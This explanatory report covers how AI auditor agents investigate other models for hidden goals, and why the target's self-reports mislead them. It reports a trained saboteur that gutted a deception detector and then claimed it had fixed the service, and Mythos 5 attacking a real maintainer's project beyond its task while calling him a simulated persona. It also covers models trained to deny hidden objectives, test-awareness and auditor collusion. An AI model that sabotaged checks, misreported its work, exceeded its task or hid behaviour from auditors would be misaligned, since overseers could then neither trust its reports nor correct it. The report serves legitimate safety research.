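# When AI auditors trust the models they audit: misleading self-reports and shared blind spots

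## How an AI agent audits another model and where it relies on the model's word

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether an AI model has goals or behavior that its developers would not want, such as flattering users, cheating on tasks or pursuing a hidden aim. Developers run these audits before they release a model, and sometimes after one has done damage. Human researchers did the first audits by hand, but increasingly another language model does the work. This model is called the auditor, or investigator agent, and the model it investigates is called the target. The auditor receives instructions and tools, questions the target, experiments on it, reads records of what it did and writes a verdict.

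Much of an auditor's evidence comes from the target model's reports about itself. These reports can be unreliable because the target may be unable to explain its behavior accurately and may conceal what it can explain. Experiments since 2025 provide evidence on how much these reports mislead auditors, whether a deceptive target could use them to steer its auditor, and whether it matters that the auditor and target often come from the same developer.

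### Why AI agents do the auditing

The most obvious reason to use an AI agent as an auditor is to save human time. In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced three auditing agents, including an investigator that searches a model for a hidden goal. It warned that people working without such help might not keep up as developers produce more models and each audit has to cover more. Its other reason was that an agent can repeat an audit from the same starting point as often as researchers like, whereas a person who has learned what is wrong with a model can't search again without that knowledge. Many copies of the agent can also run at once, so researchers can compare two tools by how often the agent succeeds with each.

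Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, similarly argue that red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, is hard to scale when it relies on human experts, who are also expensive. OpenAI adds that existing methods can miss some rare but serious failures, because fixed tests cover the failures a developer already knows about and monitoring catches only those that occur in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore gives auditor agents a large computing budget to alter tasks and environments, watch how the target responds and adjust the next attempt.

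AI agents now routinely audit other models. Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Agents also read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, after something goes wrong. A few people can't read a thousand transcripts of agents that ran for days.

### One audit from start to finish

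In a hypothetical case, a firm has built an assistant that compares suppliers' bids and recommends one. Its training has biased it towards a packaging company called Norvane. When Norvane's bid is close to another, the assistant recommends Norvane more often than the terms justify. Nobody at the firm knows about the bias, and the firm asks an auditor to check the assistant before staff start using it.

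*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), in which an investigator agent questions 56 models trained not to confess, includes the agent's full instructions. An audit of the purchasing assistant could follow the same procedure. The auditor first receives a description of the target, a list of tools and a definition of a finding. A finding is a reproducible pattern that would matter in use, together with whatever triggers it. Ordinary refusals and garbled text do not count. In AuditBench, the auditor is also told at the start that someone has planted a fault. An auditor of a real product isn't told this, and may stop looking too early.

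The auditor then asks the assistant whether it prefers any supplier and how it chooses between bids. The assistant replies that it has no preferences and weighs price, quality and delivery time. The auditor calls its tools, sends a batch of sample bids, and writes a ranked shortlist of hypotheses in a research log. The assistant may overrate fast delivery, favour large firms, or favour one firm in particular.

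To test a hypothesis, the auditor sets up comparisons that differ in a single respect. For the Norvane hypothesis, it might send the target Norvane's bid and a rival's, then the same bids with the names swapped, then a pair of bids from two other packaging firms, and finally a version with the neutral names "Supplier A" and "Supplier B". If the recommendation follows the name while the terms stay the same, the auditor has evidence of a bias. The auditor's verdict is a set of files, one for each finding, that record the trigger, the change in behaviour, word-for-word quotations from the target, similar cases that did not produce the change, and the auditor's confidence.

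In Petri, by contrast, the auditor model invents a whole scenario from a prompt, plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the target calls, according to Slater and colleagues. A separate judge model then scores the transcript. The auditor can also roll a conversation back and try a different approach, as Anthropic's diagram of the tool shows. The judge never interacts with the target, so it can base its scores only on the words and simulated actions in the transcript.

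Most of an auditor's tools are black-box tools, which use only the target's inputs and outputs. In ordinary chat, the auditor sends messages and reads the replies. With prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the target's reply, such as "The supplier I secretly prefer is", and the target has to continue from there. Sampling the user's turn means having the target write what the user would say next, which can bring out material that the target has learned to keep out of its own replies. Auditors can also skim many conversations using transcript summaries, in which another model describes each conversation in a few lines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool, Inspect Scout, that runs this sort of analysis over thousands of transcripts in parallel.

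White-box tools read or change the target's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many have a recognisable subject, such as regulation or computer code. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the auditor adds to the activations to shift the target's replies in a chosen direction. To make one for honesty, Sheshadri and colleagues run the target on an honest and a dishonest version of the same exchange and subtract one set of activations from the other. While the target writes, the auditor adds this difference, *v*, multiplied by a chosen strength, *α*, to each activation *h*, which becomes *h* + *αv*.

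### Where the target's word gets in

Self-report covers anything the target says about its own goals, behaviour, reasoning or inner states. In the audit above, it appears outside the interview as well as in it.

The obvious self-reports are direct answers, such as "I weigh price, quality and delivery time." A denial is also a direct answer, but it can be particularly harmful because it affects what the auditor tests next. If the assistant denies favoring a supplier and the auditor believes it, the auditor may never put supplier bias on its shortlist, and then no later experiment can correct the mistake.

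An auditor also relies on the model's word when it asks the model to explain an action. When the auditor asks why the assistant recommended Norvane, the assistant cites delivery time. That reason is relevant and may be true of the bid, but it may have had nothing to do with the choice. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case, involving a model the researchers had trained to sabotage its developer. When asked to repair a crashing program that scans AI outputs for signs of deception, the model made the program's pattern-loading functions return empty lists. It then reported that it had fixed the service by simplifying the detector. Anyone who read only that report would think the repair had succeeded, but the edits show that it hadn't.

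Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and auditors can often read it. This reasoning can reveal things that the reply conceals. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When translating a sentence into French, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and picks the feminine endings. When asked directly, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user's gender and should deny knowing, and then denies it in its reply. An auditor who reads the reasoning can see that the denial is false. But the reasoning is also text that the target produces about itself, so it is not guaranteed to be complete or accurate.

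The target's claims are hardest to notice when they enter an audit through summaries. The target writes that it chose Norvane for its delivery time, and the summarising model writes that the assistant chose the bid with the better delivery time. The summary now presents the target's claim as the summariser's own observation, and an auditor who sees only the summary cannot tell that it came from the target. A similar problem arose in the Hugging Face investigation, where AI analysts adopted the view of the agents they studied.

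Some white-box tools still rely on the model's word. A sparse autoencoder returns features, but an auditor who steers the target still relies on its answers, and steering may make it confess to a goal or behaviour it does not have. Prefilling carries the same risk. If the auditor begins the target's answer with "The supplier I secretly prefer is", the target has to name a supplier even if it has no secret preference. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) recommends treating an agent's self-reports as claims to check against the environment, which for the purchasing assistant means its actual recommendations.

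### Four routes to the same clean report

Suppose the auditor reports that it found no evidence of supplier bias, that the target states it weighs price, quality and delivery time, and that the target's explanations fit that statement. The report is wrong, and at least four things could have caused the error.

The assistant may not know. The leaning is there in its behaviour, but nothing connects it to what the assistant says about itself. Asked for a reason, it composes the one a sensible purchaser would give. This is confabulation: a plausible self-report that does not come from knowledge of what it describes, made without intent to deceive. What the assistant lacks is introspective access, the ability to report a fact about itself because that fact holds. Cooney and colleagues think it likely that training could produce a model with bad goals that it could not report even if it were honest.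 Models voice the worry as well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the concern that the model expresses most often in the welfare assessment is that its self-reports may be invalid, since training may have taught it to answer positively. (That is itself a self-report.)

The assistant may also be lying. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief behind it. So a denial may not be a lie even if someone deliberately trained the assistant to make it.

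An assistant that denies favoring Norvane may be lying or may not know that it does. Swapping the names on the bids shows only that the leaning exists, so the auditor needs a question that could reveal the assistant's knowledge of it and that the assistant has less reason to guard against. The auditor could ask which of two equal bids a copy of the assistant would recommend. If the assistant keeps predicting Norvane while denying any preference, it probably knows about the leaning. The auditor should also ask a second model to predict the copy's choices, in case Norvane's reputation is enough to guess from. Predictions that favor neither bidder are weaker evidence that the assistant doesn't know, because a careful liar would fake those too.

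The fault may instead lie in the auditor's reasoning. For example, Norvane may have won nearly every close contest among fifty sample bids, but the auditor accepted the target's explanation for each one and never counted the wins. Or the auditor may have swapped the bidders' names only on bids where one price was far lower, so a slight bias would not show. To check for such errors, a competent second reader can review the auditor's log with the target's explanations removed. The reader may find a pattern in the evidence that the auditor missed, or find that the auditor never ran the right comparison.

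Resemblance between auditor and target is harder to isolate. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones. The auditor and target then belong to one model family, with the same developer and much of the same training. If the assistant learned to favour Norvane from text that the auditor was also trained on, the auditor will judge each recommendation of Norvane to be sound. This is a shared blind spot, a fault that both miss more often than independent errors would predict. Suppose the target fails to report 30% of its faults and the auditor's own tests miss 20%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, of the faults, so an overlap of 15% would mean that the errors are linked.

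An auditor may miss a bias in a related model because the bias is hard for any auditor to find, rather than because the two are related. To test this, researchers would swap the auditors as well as the names. An equally capable auditor from another model family would examine the same assistant, and both auditors would examine a similarly biased assistant from that other family. Missing the bias only in its own family would suggest that resemblance is the cause, while missing it in both would mean the auditor is poor. An auditor could also collude by noticing the bias and knowingly withholding it. Its log might then contain a test that revealed the bias but was left out of the verdict. Carelessness could cause the same omission, and the auditor's explanation for it would be another self-report.

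These causes combine, because a confabulated reason does damage only if the auditor fails to check it, and a related model may be the auditor least likely to check. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or might be in a test, also weakens the tests. OpenAI observes that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in simulated tools and data. Two bids that are identical except for the name look like a test, and an assistant that noticed could choose evenly between them only during the audit.

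### Why researchers plant the faults

We know the Norvane model is biased only because the example stipulates it. In a real audit, nobody can tell from a clean report whether the model has no fault or the auditor missed one. To measure how often auditors go wrong, researchers need models whose faults they already know, and they usually get them by building the faults in.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. One common method starts with a written instruction to behave badly in a specific way. The researchers collect the model's replies under that instruction, then train the model on those replies with the instruction removed, so that it behaves the same way unprompted. Another method trains the model on documents that describe the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then train the model not to confess, because a target that admits everything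 when asked is a poor stand-in for one that hides something. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, estimated that one elaborate early organism took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, and guessed that another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

In an auditing game, one team builds a model organism with planted faults, and auditors who do not know what the faults are try to identify them. Marks points out that because the faults are known in advance, researchers can count the ones an auditor missed as well as its false alarms. With an ordinary model, they can check whether the reported faults are real, but they have no list of the ones that went unreported. Including some unaltered models in the game also helps, because it exposes an auditor that reports faults in every model.

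Planted faults may differ from those that arise by accident, and Marks warns of methods that would work only on model organisms. Self-reports are a further difficulty because planting a behaviour tells researchers what the target does but not what it believes. To call its denial a lie, they need separate evidence that it believes the opposite, and Cooney and colleagues point out that gathering this evidence is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore confirm that a model is lying only when the lie shows up somewhere, such as in its visible reasoning.

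## Experiments on whether models describe themselves accurately

Even if the purchasing assistant were doing its best to answer truthfully, its account of how it picks suppliers could still be wrong. The auditor would want to know how often an honest model is wrong about itself, but researchers can measure that only if they have another way to find out what happened inside the model. Using two methods from 2025, they could either trace the computation that led to an answer and compare it with the model's explanation, or alter the model's activations and check whether it reported the change.

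### How Claude added 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published case studies based on circuit tracing, a method for working out which features inside a model activate which others as it produces an answer. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59 to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

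The trace showed that the model ran two calculations in parallel, rather than adding the columns and carrying a one as it had said. One estimated the size of the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

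Haiku probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training on text rewarded it for producing the right total, whatever internal method it used. The explanations in that text came from people, who carry the one, and training did not require Haiku's explanation to match its own method.

The answer therefore counts as a confabulation. To be lying, Haiku would have had to represent its real method and be disposed to conceal it. The trace shows the model carrying out the two calculations but gives no sign that it also represented how it was adding, and it could do the calculations without knowing this. A trace of one sum can't rule out a hidden belief elsewhere in the network, but nothing about the case gives us reason to assume one.

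More charitably, the model may have taken "how did you get that?" as a request to show that 95 is right. People often answer the question that way too, and the reply does correctly justify the answer. It would still mislead an auditor who wants to know what caused the answer. The purchasing assistant's remark about delivery time may also be a justification rather than an account of the cause. Checking whether the reason is a good one won't expose the problem, just as checking Haiku's arithmetic wouldn't.

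The example covers one kind of task and one small model that was superseded long ago. It shows that a model can give a fluent, sensible explanation that is wrong about how it reached its answer, but not how often this happens.

### Injecting a concept and asking what the model notices

A correct self-report is harder to interpret than a false one, because a model can be right about itself without introspecting. For example, Claude can accurately call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to do so in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, tries to separate such cases from introspection. It requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This influence must also run inside the model, which excludes cases where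 the model infers its state from its own output. A model that has just written three sentences about the sea can tell from the text that it has been thinking about the sea, but so can any reader.

The last requirement is that the model register the state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin its answer with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. The report would be true, and the internal state would have caused it, but the model would not have recognised that state before saying the word.

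To test this, the researchers used concept injection. They made a steering vector for "all caps" from a prompt in capital letters and a comparison prompt. They told the model that they might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials, they added the vector while the model read the question and replied. Auditors steer a model to change its answers, but these researchers wanted to know whether the model could tell that someone was steering it.

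A correct report had to say that there was an injected thought and identify the concept. In the capitals example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought straight away and connected it with loudness or shouting. The timing matters because the model had not yet written anything from which it could infer the concept.

At best, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials. They did so when the researchers injected the concept at a suitable strength about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Some other models also succeeded, but less often. When the researchers injected nothing, the production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

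The 20% success rate is meaningful because the model raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. A model that said yes at random a fifth of the time would have raised about 20, and its chance of raising none is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. (Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.) Guessing is also unlikely to explain the correct names, because the prompt doesn't list the concepts to choose from. The yes-or-no question at least partly addresses the "love" problem, because a tendency to say "shouting" doesn't by itself produce the word "yes". To answer yes, the model has to infer from that tendency that something unusual is present. The researchers regard this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, but acknowledge that they did not show such a representation directly.

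Another of their experiments used prefilling, a technique that auditors also use. The researchers prefilled the model's reply with an out-of-place word, "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. But if they also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model replied that it had intended the word. So the model's answers about its intentions seem to depend on its earlier activations as well as the text. This is evidence of introspective access, but it also shows that the model can be fooled, because the researchers had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

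It is unclear how far this result carries over to an audit. The model failed four times in five, even in a favourable setting that the experimenters had searched for. An injected concept also arrives suddenly from outside, and the prompt has warned the model to expect it, whereas a leaning towards Norvane would be part of how the assistant normally works. When Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", the researchers could confirm only that it had noticed a thought and named it. The description may be embellishment. A single answer can therefore combine a grounded observation with a confabulated account of what it was like, in the same confident tone.

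A later study by Macar, Yang and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, varied the prompts and found a similar pattern of moderate detection rates and no false positives. Detection was strongest when the model was in the assistant role it learns in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. The researchers infer that post-training largely brings out the ability. Jack Lindsey worked on both sets of experiments, so the study isn't an independent replication, but it makes it less likely that the original result depended on one lucky wording.

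### What Mythos 5 said about an attack and what it did

Auditors also ask models about right and wrong, for instance whether an action would harm someone. A model can answer sincerely and correctly, and its answer can still be a poor guide to what it will do. The best evidence for this is an incident in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, it instead tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The attempted attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

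In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. When a long task outgrows what a model can hold, a summary replaces the full transcript. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real. They ran two branches from each edited summary. In one, Mythos 5 continued its task while another model simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the outside world. In the other, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer and what the test permitted.

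The two branches gave different results. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 edits in place it attacked in every run the researchers observed. It mostly stopped only when they added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

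Six of the seven models the researchers tested showed a gap of this kind, including two from OpenAI. The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, which may partly be because it was more aware that it was in a test. But it gave the same answer as the others when asked about harm, so an auditor who had only those answers could not have distinguished it from the model that always attacked.

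Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These replays started from one point in the transcript, so the figures aren't directly comparable with AISI's, but they also suggest that models differ far more in this behavior than in their self-reports about it.

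There is little reason to think Mythos 5 was lying when it called the attack harmful. The answer was correct, and the questions concerned the maintainer and the scope of the test, so the model had not promised to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long and difficult tasks, though they could not test this without details of the training. A question about harm may also prompt the model to consider harm in a way that the task does not. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the rest, the model may never have considered whether the attack was harmful, even though it readily said so in the interview.

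The "persona" explanation doesn't account well for Mythos 5's attacks. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, evidence strong enough to reverse its answers should also have reduced the attacks. In the branch where it was working, though, Mythos 5 may still have assumed that the maintainer was simulated, and it often made that claim while attacking. But the claim rested on weak evidence. Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which a human using such an assistant would also have. The researchers searched the models' answers about the maintainer for 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" because careless errors would be expected to fall on both sides,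 whereas these all favoured going ahead with the attack.

Mythos 5's explanation is worse for an auditor than Haiku's claim that it carried the one, which misdescribed a harmless method. Mythos 5 made an attack look like a permitted part of an exercise, so an auditor who accepted the explanation would have passed the transcript as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic similarly concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model had justified it in its reasoning.

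### Whether training can make self-reports accurate

Self-reports could still become more reliable. In the injection experiments, the most capable models did best, and versions of older Claude models that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better than the standard ones, so some of the failures came from unwillingness to take part. If post-training can bring out an existing ability, developers could presumably train for it deliberately.

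Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried something close to this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had the model generate 385 school-level factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and checked the answers with Claude Sonnet 4. They then built two short conversations from each question, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers incorrectly. In both, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, deliberately teaching it to make mistakes so that it would have some to admit.

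They then gave the model long tasks with a second, secret objective. In one, it had to arrange travel for a conference while booking only American Airlines flights, although these were far more expensive. (The purchasing assistant's bias is similar, except that nobody wrote it down.) The instructions told the model to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards the researchers asked whether it had hidden goals, and put the same question to copies that had received no secret objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true:

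F1 = 2 × true admissions ÷ (2 × true admissions + false admissions + missed objectives)

The ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it never admitted anything. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on average, which is the score that, for example, 97 true admissions, one false one and three misses would give. Its false admission rate was 0 to 1%, so the training had not just taught it to say yes. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none. It still confessed when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use.

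This is an impressive result from 770 trivia questions, but the training made GPT-4.1 more willing to report facts it already had access to. Each secret objective was written in its instructions. Its wrong trivia answers were in the conversation, and it mostly knew the right ones. The result doesn't show whether similar training would help a model report a leaning that exists only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and some models don't know about behaviour that training gave them. Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

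The pessimistic case is that training can make models' self-reports more plausible without making them more accurate, and can even make them less accurate. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce convincing introspection without doing any. Post-training then rewards answers that human raters, or models imitating them, prefer. The raters see the answers but not the activations. Raters scoring Haiku's explanation of its sum would have thought the schoolbook version was correct and mistaken a true account of two parallel estimates for a strange error.

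In *Spilling the Beans*, questions about whether the model was causing harm worked worst at revealing hidden objectives, which fits this worry. This is partly because an overpriced flight isn't obviously harmful. But Li and colleagues also suspect that training on human feedback has made models more reluctant to apply words like "harmful" to themselves than words like "non-compliant". If they are right, a model's answer about the same conduct can depend on which word the auditor uses.

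The two cases are compatible because they concern different questions. Training can reward accuracy where the trainer knows the truth independently. Li and colleagues knew which trivia answers were wrong because each question came with a correct answer that a second model had checked. Researchers who inject a concept know what they injected, so they could in principle train a model to report it, and they could do the same with a goal planted in a model organism. But nobody has an independent answer to the ordinary question of why the assistant preferred one bid to another. The hope is that accuracy learned on the known cases would extend to the unknown ones. The transfer from trivia to secret objectives is encouraging, but it involved only things that a model can read or look up. So far, there is much better evidence that training makes models more candid than that it improves their access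 to their own internal states. The injection researchers also speculate that a model with more insight into itself might deceive more skilfully.

### What an auditor can infer from a sincere answer

The injection figures allow a rough estimate of how much an honest denial should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the purchasing assistant has a hidden leaning. Suppose also that the assistant would report such a leaning 20% of the time if it had one, and never if it didn't. A sincere yes would raise the probability to 100%, and a sincere no would lower it to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 44%. The drop may be even smaller in practice, because the 20% comes from concepts that researchers inserted under good conditions. If the assistant has no access to its leaning at all, its denial leaves the probability at 50%.

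Repeating the question doesn't help much, because a model can give the same confabulation each time. Li and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept the details that appeared in at least half of the replies. This is a sensible way to remove random variation, but if Haiku described carrying the one every time, the auditor would keep that mistake.

The auditor can put more weight on a sincere report about something the model can read, such as its instructions or a tool's results, and can often check that report against the record. A model's moral judgement doesn't assure the auditor that the model will act on it, but it can show what the model is able to conclude. When Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm a real person, it showed that it could reach that conclusion from the information in its summary. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the attack, and the investigator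 has reason to examine how the model behaves during long tasks.

An auditor can treat the reasons a model gives for its choices as hypotheses and test them. If the assistant says it picked Norvane for its delivery time, the auditor can make Norvane's delivery slower than its rival's and run the comparison again. If the assistant now picks the rival, the result gives its explanation some support. If it still recommends Norvane but now cites the price, delivery time wasn't decisive, and the auditor has reason to suspect that the assistant comes up with its explanations after it chooses.

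## AuditBench, where an investigator agent questions 56 models trained not to confess

A model that has learned not to disclose its behaviour gives an auditor fewer leads than a sincere one. AuditBench measures how often an AI investigator finds the behaviour planted in such models. It grew out of a single model that Anthropic built as a puzzle for human researchers.

### The model that put chocolate in sushi

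For the game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores their replies by imitating human judges. The team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, and trained the chatbot on documents that presented these errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, and it exploited the other five as well. Only the belief that reward models score them highly connects the 52 behaviours, so the researchers concluded that the chatbot was seeking high scores in general.

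At first the model readily admitted this, so the researchers trained it never to give the real reason for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. When an auditor asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model said vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

This reply is probably closer to a lie than to a confabulation like Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59, because the chocolate model had stated its real motive until training stopped it. However, the training may have made the reply automatic.

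Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the problem by locating the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. Once a team knew what to ask about, it could also get the full list of errors from the model, which hid its motive but still answered factual questions about what reward models score highly.

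In July 2025 Anthropic set its investigator agent the same problem. The agent could chat with the target, search the training data and use interpretability tools, and it solved the game in 13% of runs. One weakness was that it fixed on an early hypothesis, which is a problem in this game because the target has dozens of real oddities to find. In a demonstration, the agent suspected that a target recommended bottled water too often, tested the idea and confirmed it. An agent that settles on a finding like this in the hidden-objective game has correctly identified a symptom but missed the objective that causes it.

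Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling can help even if no single run reasons any better. If four independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would find the correct answer about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), although something would still have to identify which answer was correct. Anthropic used this game both to develop the agent and to test it, so the success rates may be different for other targets.

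### Fourteen behaviours, each planted four ways

To compare auditing tools on more than one target, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. One target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another favours Russia's interests, but only when discussing policy.

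The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some targets on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. After training on these documents, Llama acts as they describe when it is told in its instructions that it is PRISM-4.

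Before any training against confession, the document-trained targets described their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained ones on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 summary. The researchers consider even 9% surprising evidence of introspection, because these targets were trained on examples of the behaviour but no description of it. The low figure also means that a demonstration-trained target that denies its behaviour may be unable to identify it.

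The next step was to train the targets not to confess. An automated interrogator drew confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote each reply to remove the admission. Half the targets learned to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning. The other half were trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. KTO worked better. In the first version of the benchmark, it cut confessions to about 1% for demonstration-trained targets and 2% for document-trained ones. The combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession gives 56 targets.

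About 11% of the examples in the KTO training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply, so some targets continued past their own reply and invented the user's next message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained those targets and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the corrected models.

### Ten guesses and 16 runs

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It can always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most versions of the test it has one more kind of tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then reduces its findings to at most ten descriptions of the hidden behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is given the right answer, counts the run as a success if any of the ten matches it. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target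 with each set of tools, so each overall figure is based on 896 runs.

This is a generous way to score an audit, because the auditor isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses. A developer who received ten findings, only one of them real, would have a lot of checking to do. The auditor also knows that there is something to find. The success rates therefore measure how often the auditor's final list included the right idea, which is easier than reaching the right verdict.

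These are the rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report across all 56 targets:

| What the auditor could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded sampling of the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

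In text completion, the target continues a piece of text, such as the opening of an internal memo, without the usual chat formatting. "Scaffolded" means that another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the auditor the whole batch. The improvement came from this help with writing prompts. Without it, auditors with text completion, user-turn sampling or prefilling scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it. When it could prefill, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

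Most of the improvement came from the document-trained targets. With scaffolded text completion, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with supervised training against confession and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since the overall average was 58.0%, its average on the demonstration-trained targets must have been only about 31%. This is probably because the document-trained targets learned their behaviour from documents, so asking them to continue a document brings some of that material back. The human teams in the earlier game had a similar advantage, since the training data contained the explanation they needed. If the purchasing assistant picked up its leaning towards Norvane by accident, there may be no text that describes it.

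White-box tools gave a smaller and less reliable benefit. On the easiest group of targets, which were trained on documents and given supervised training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the KTO targets, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

The hardest group combined demonstrations with KTO. The auditor's average success rate across all the tools was 22.2% on this group, compared with 51.3% on the easiest. It did worse on the hardest group with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and the best tool added only 2.1 points. These results may also matter most for real audits, because a model that picks up a fault in ordinary training is more likely to have seen examples of the behaviour than a report describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, argue that nobody yet knows which kind of target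 will best resemble future models.

### How steering for honesty produced false confessions

Honesty steering should have been the most direct way to get a target to confess. For each question, the tool returned a normal reply and one that the target wrote while the honesty vector was shifting its activations. An auditor that sees the replies differ will naturally assume that the steered reply contains what the target was hiding.

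Steered targets often admitted to misalignment that they did not have, and the auditor noticed the contrast with the normal reply and investigated the false confession. Suppose the purchasing assistant, under steering, confessed that it was secretly designed to collect users' data. An auditor could spend the rest of its run looking for data collection and never try swapping the names on two bids. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the steering tool lowered the auditor's performance on every type of target, including by 11 points on the easiest ones.

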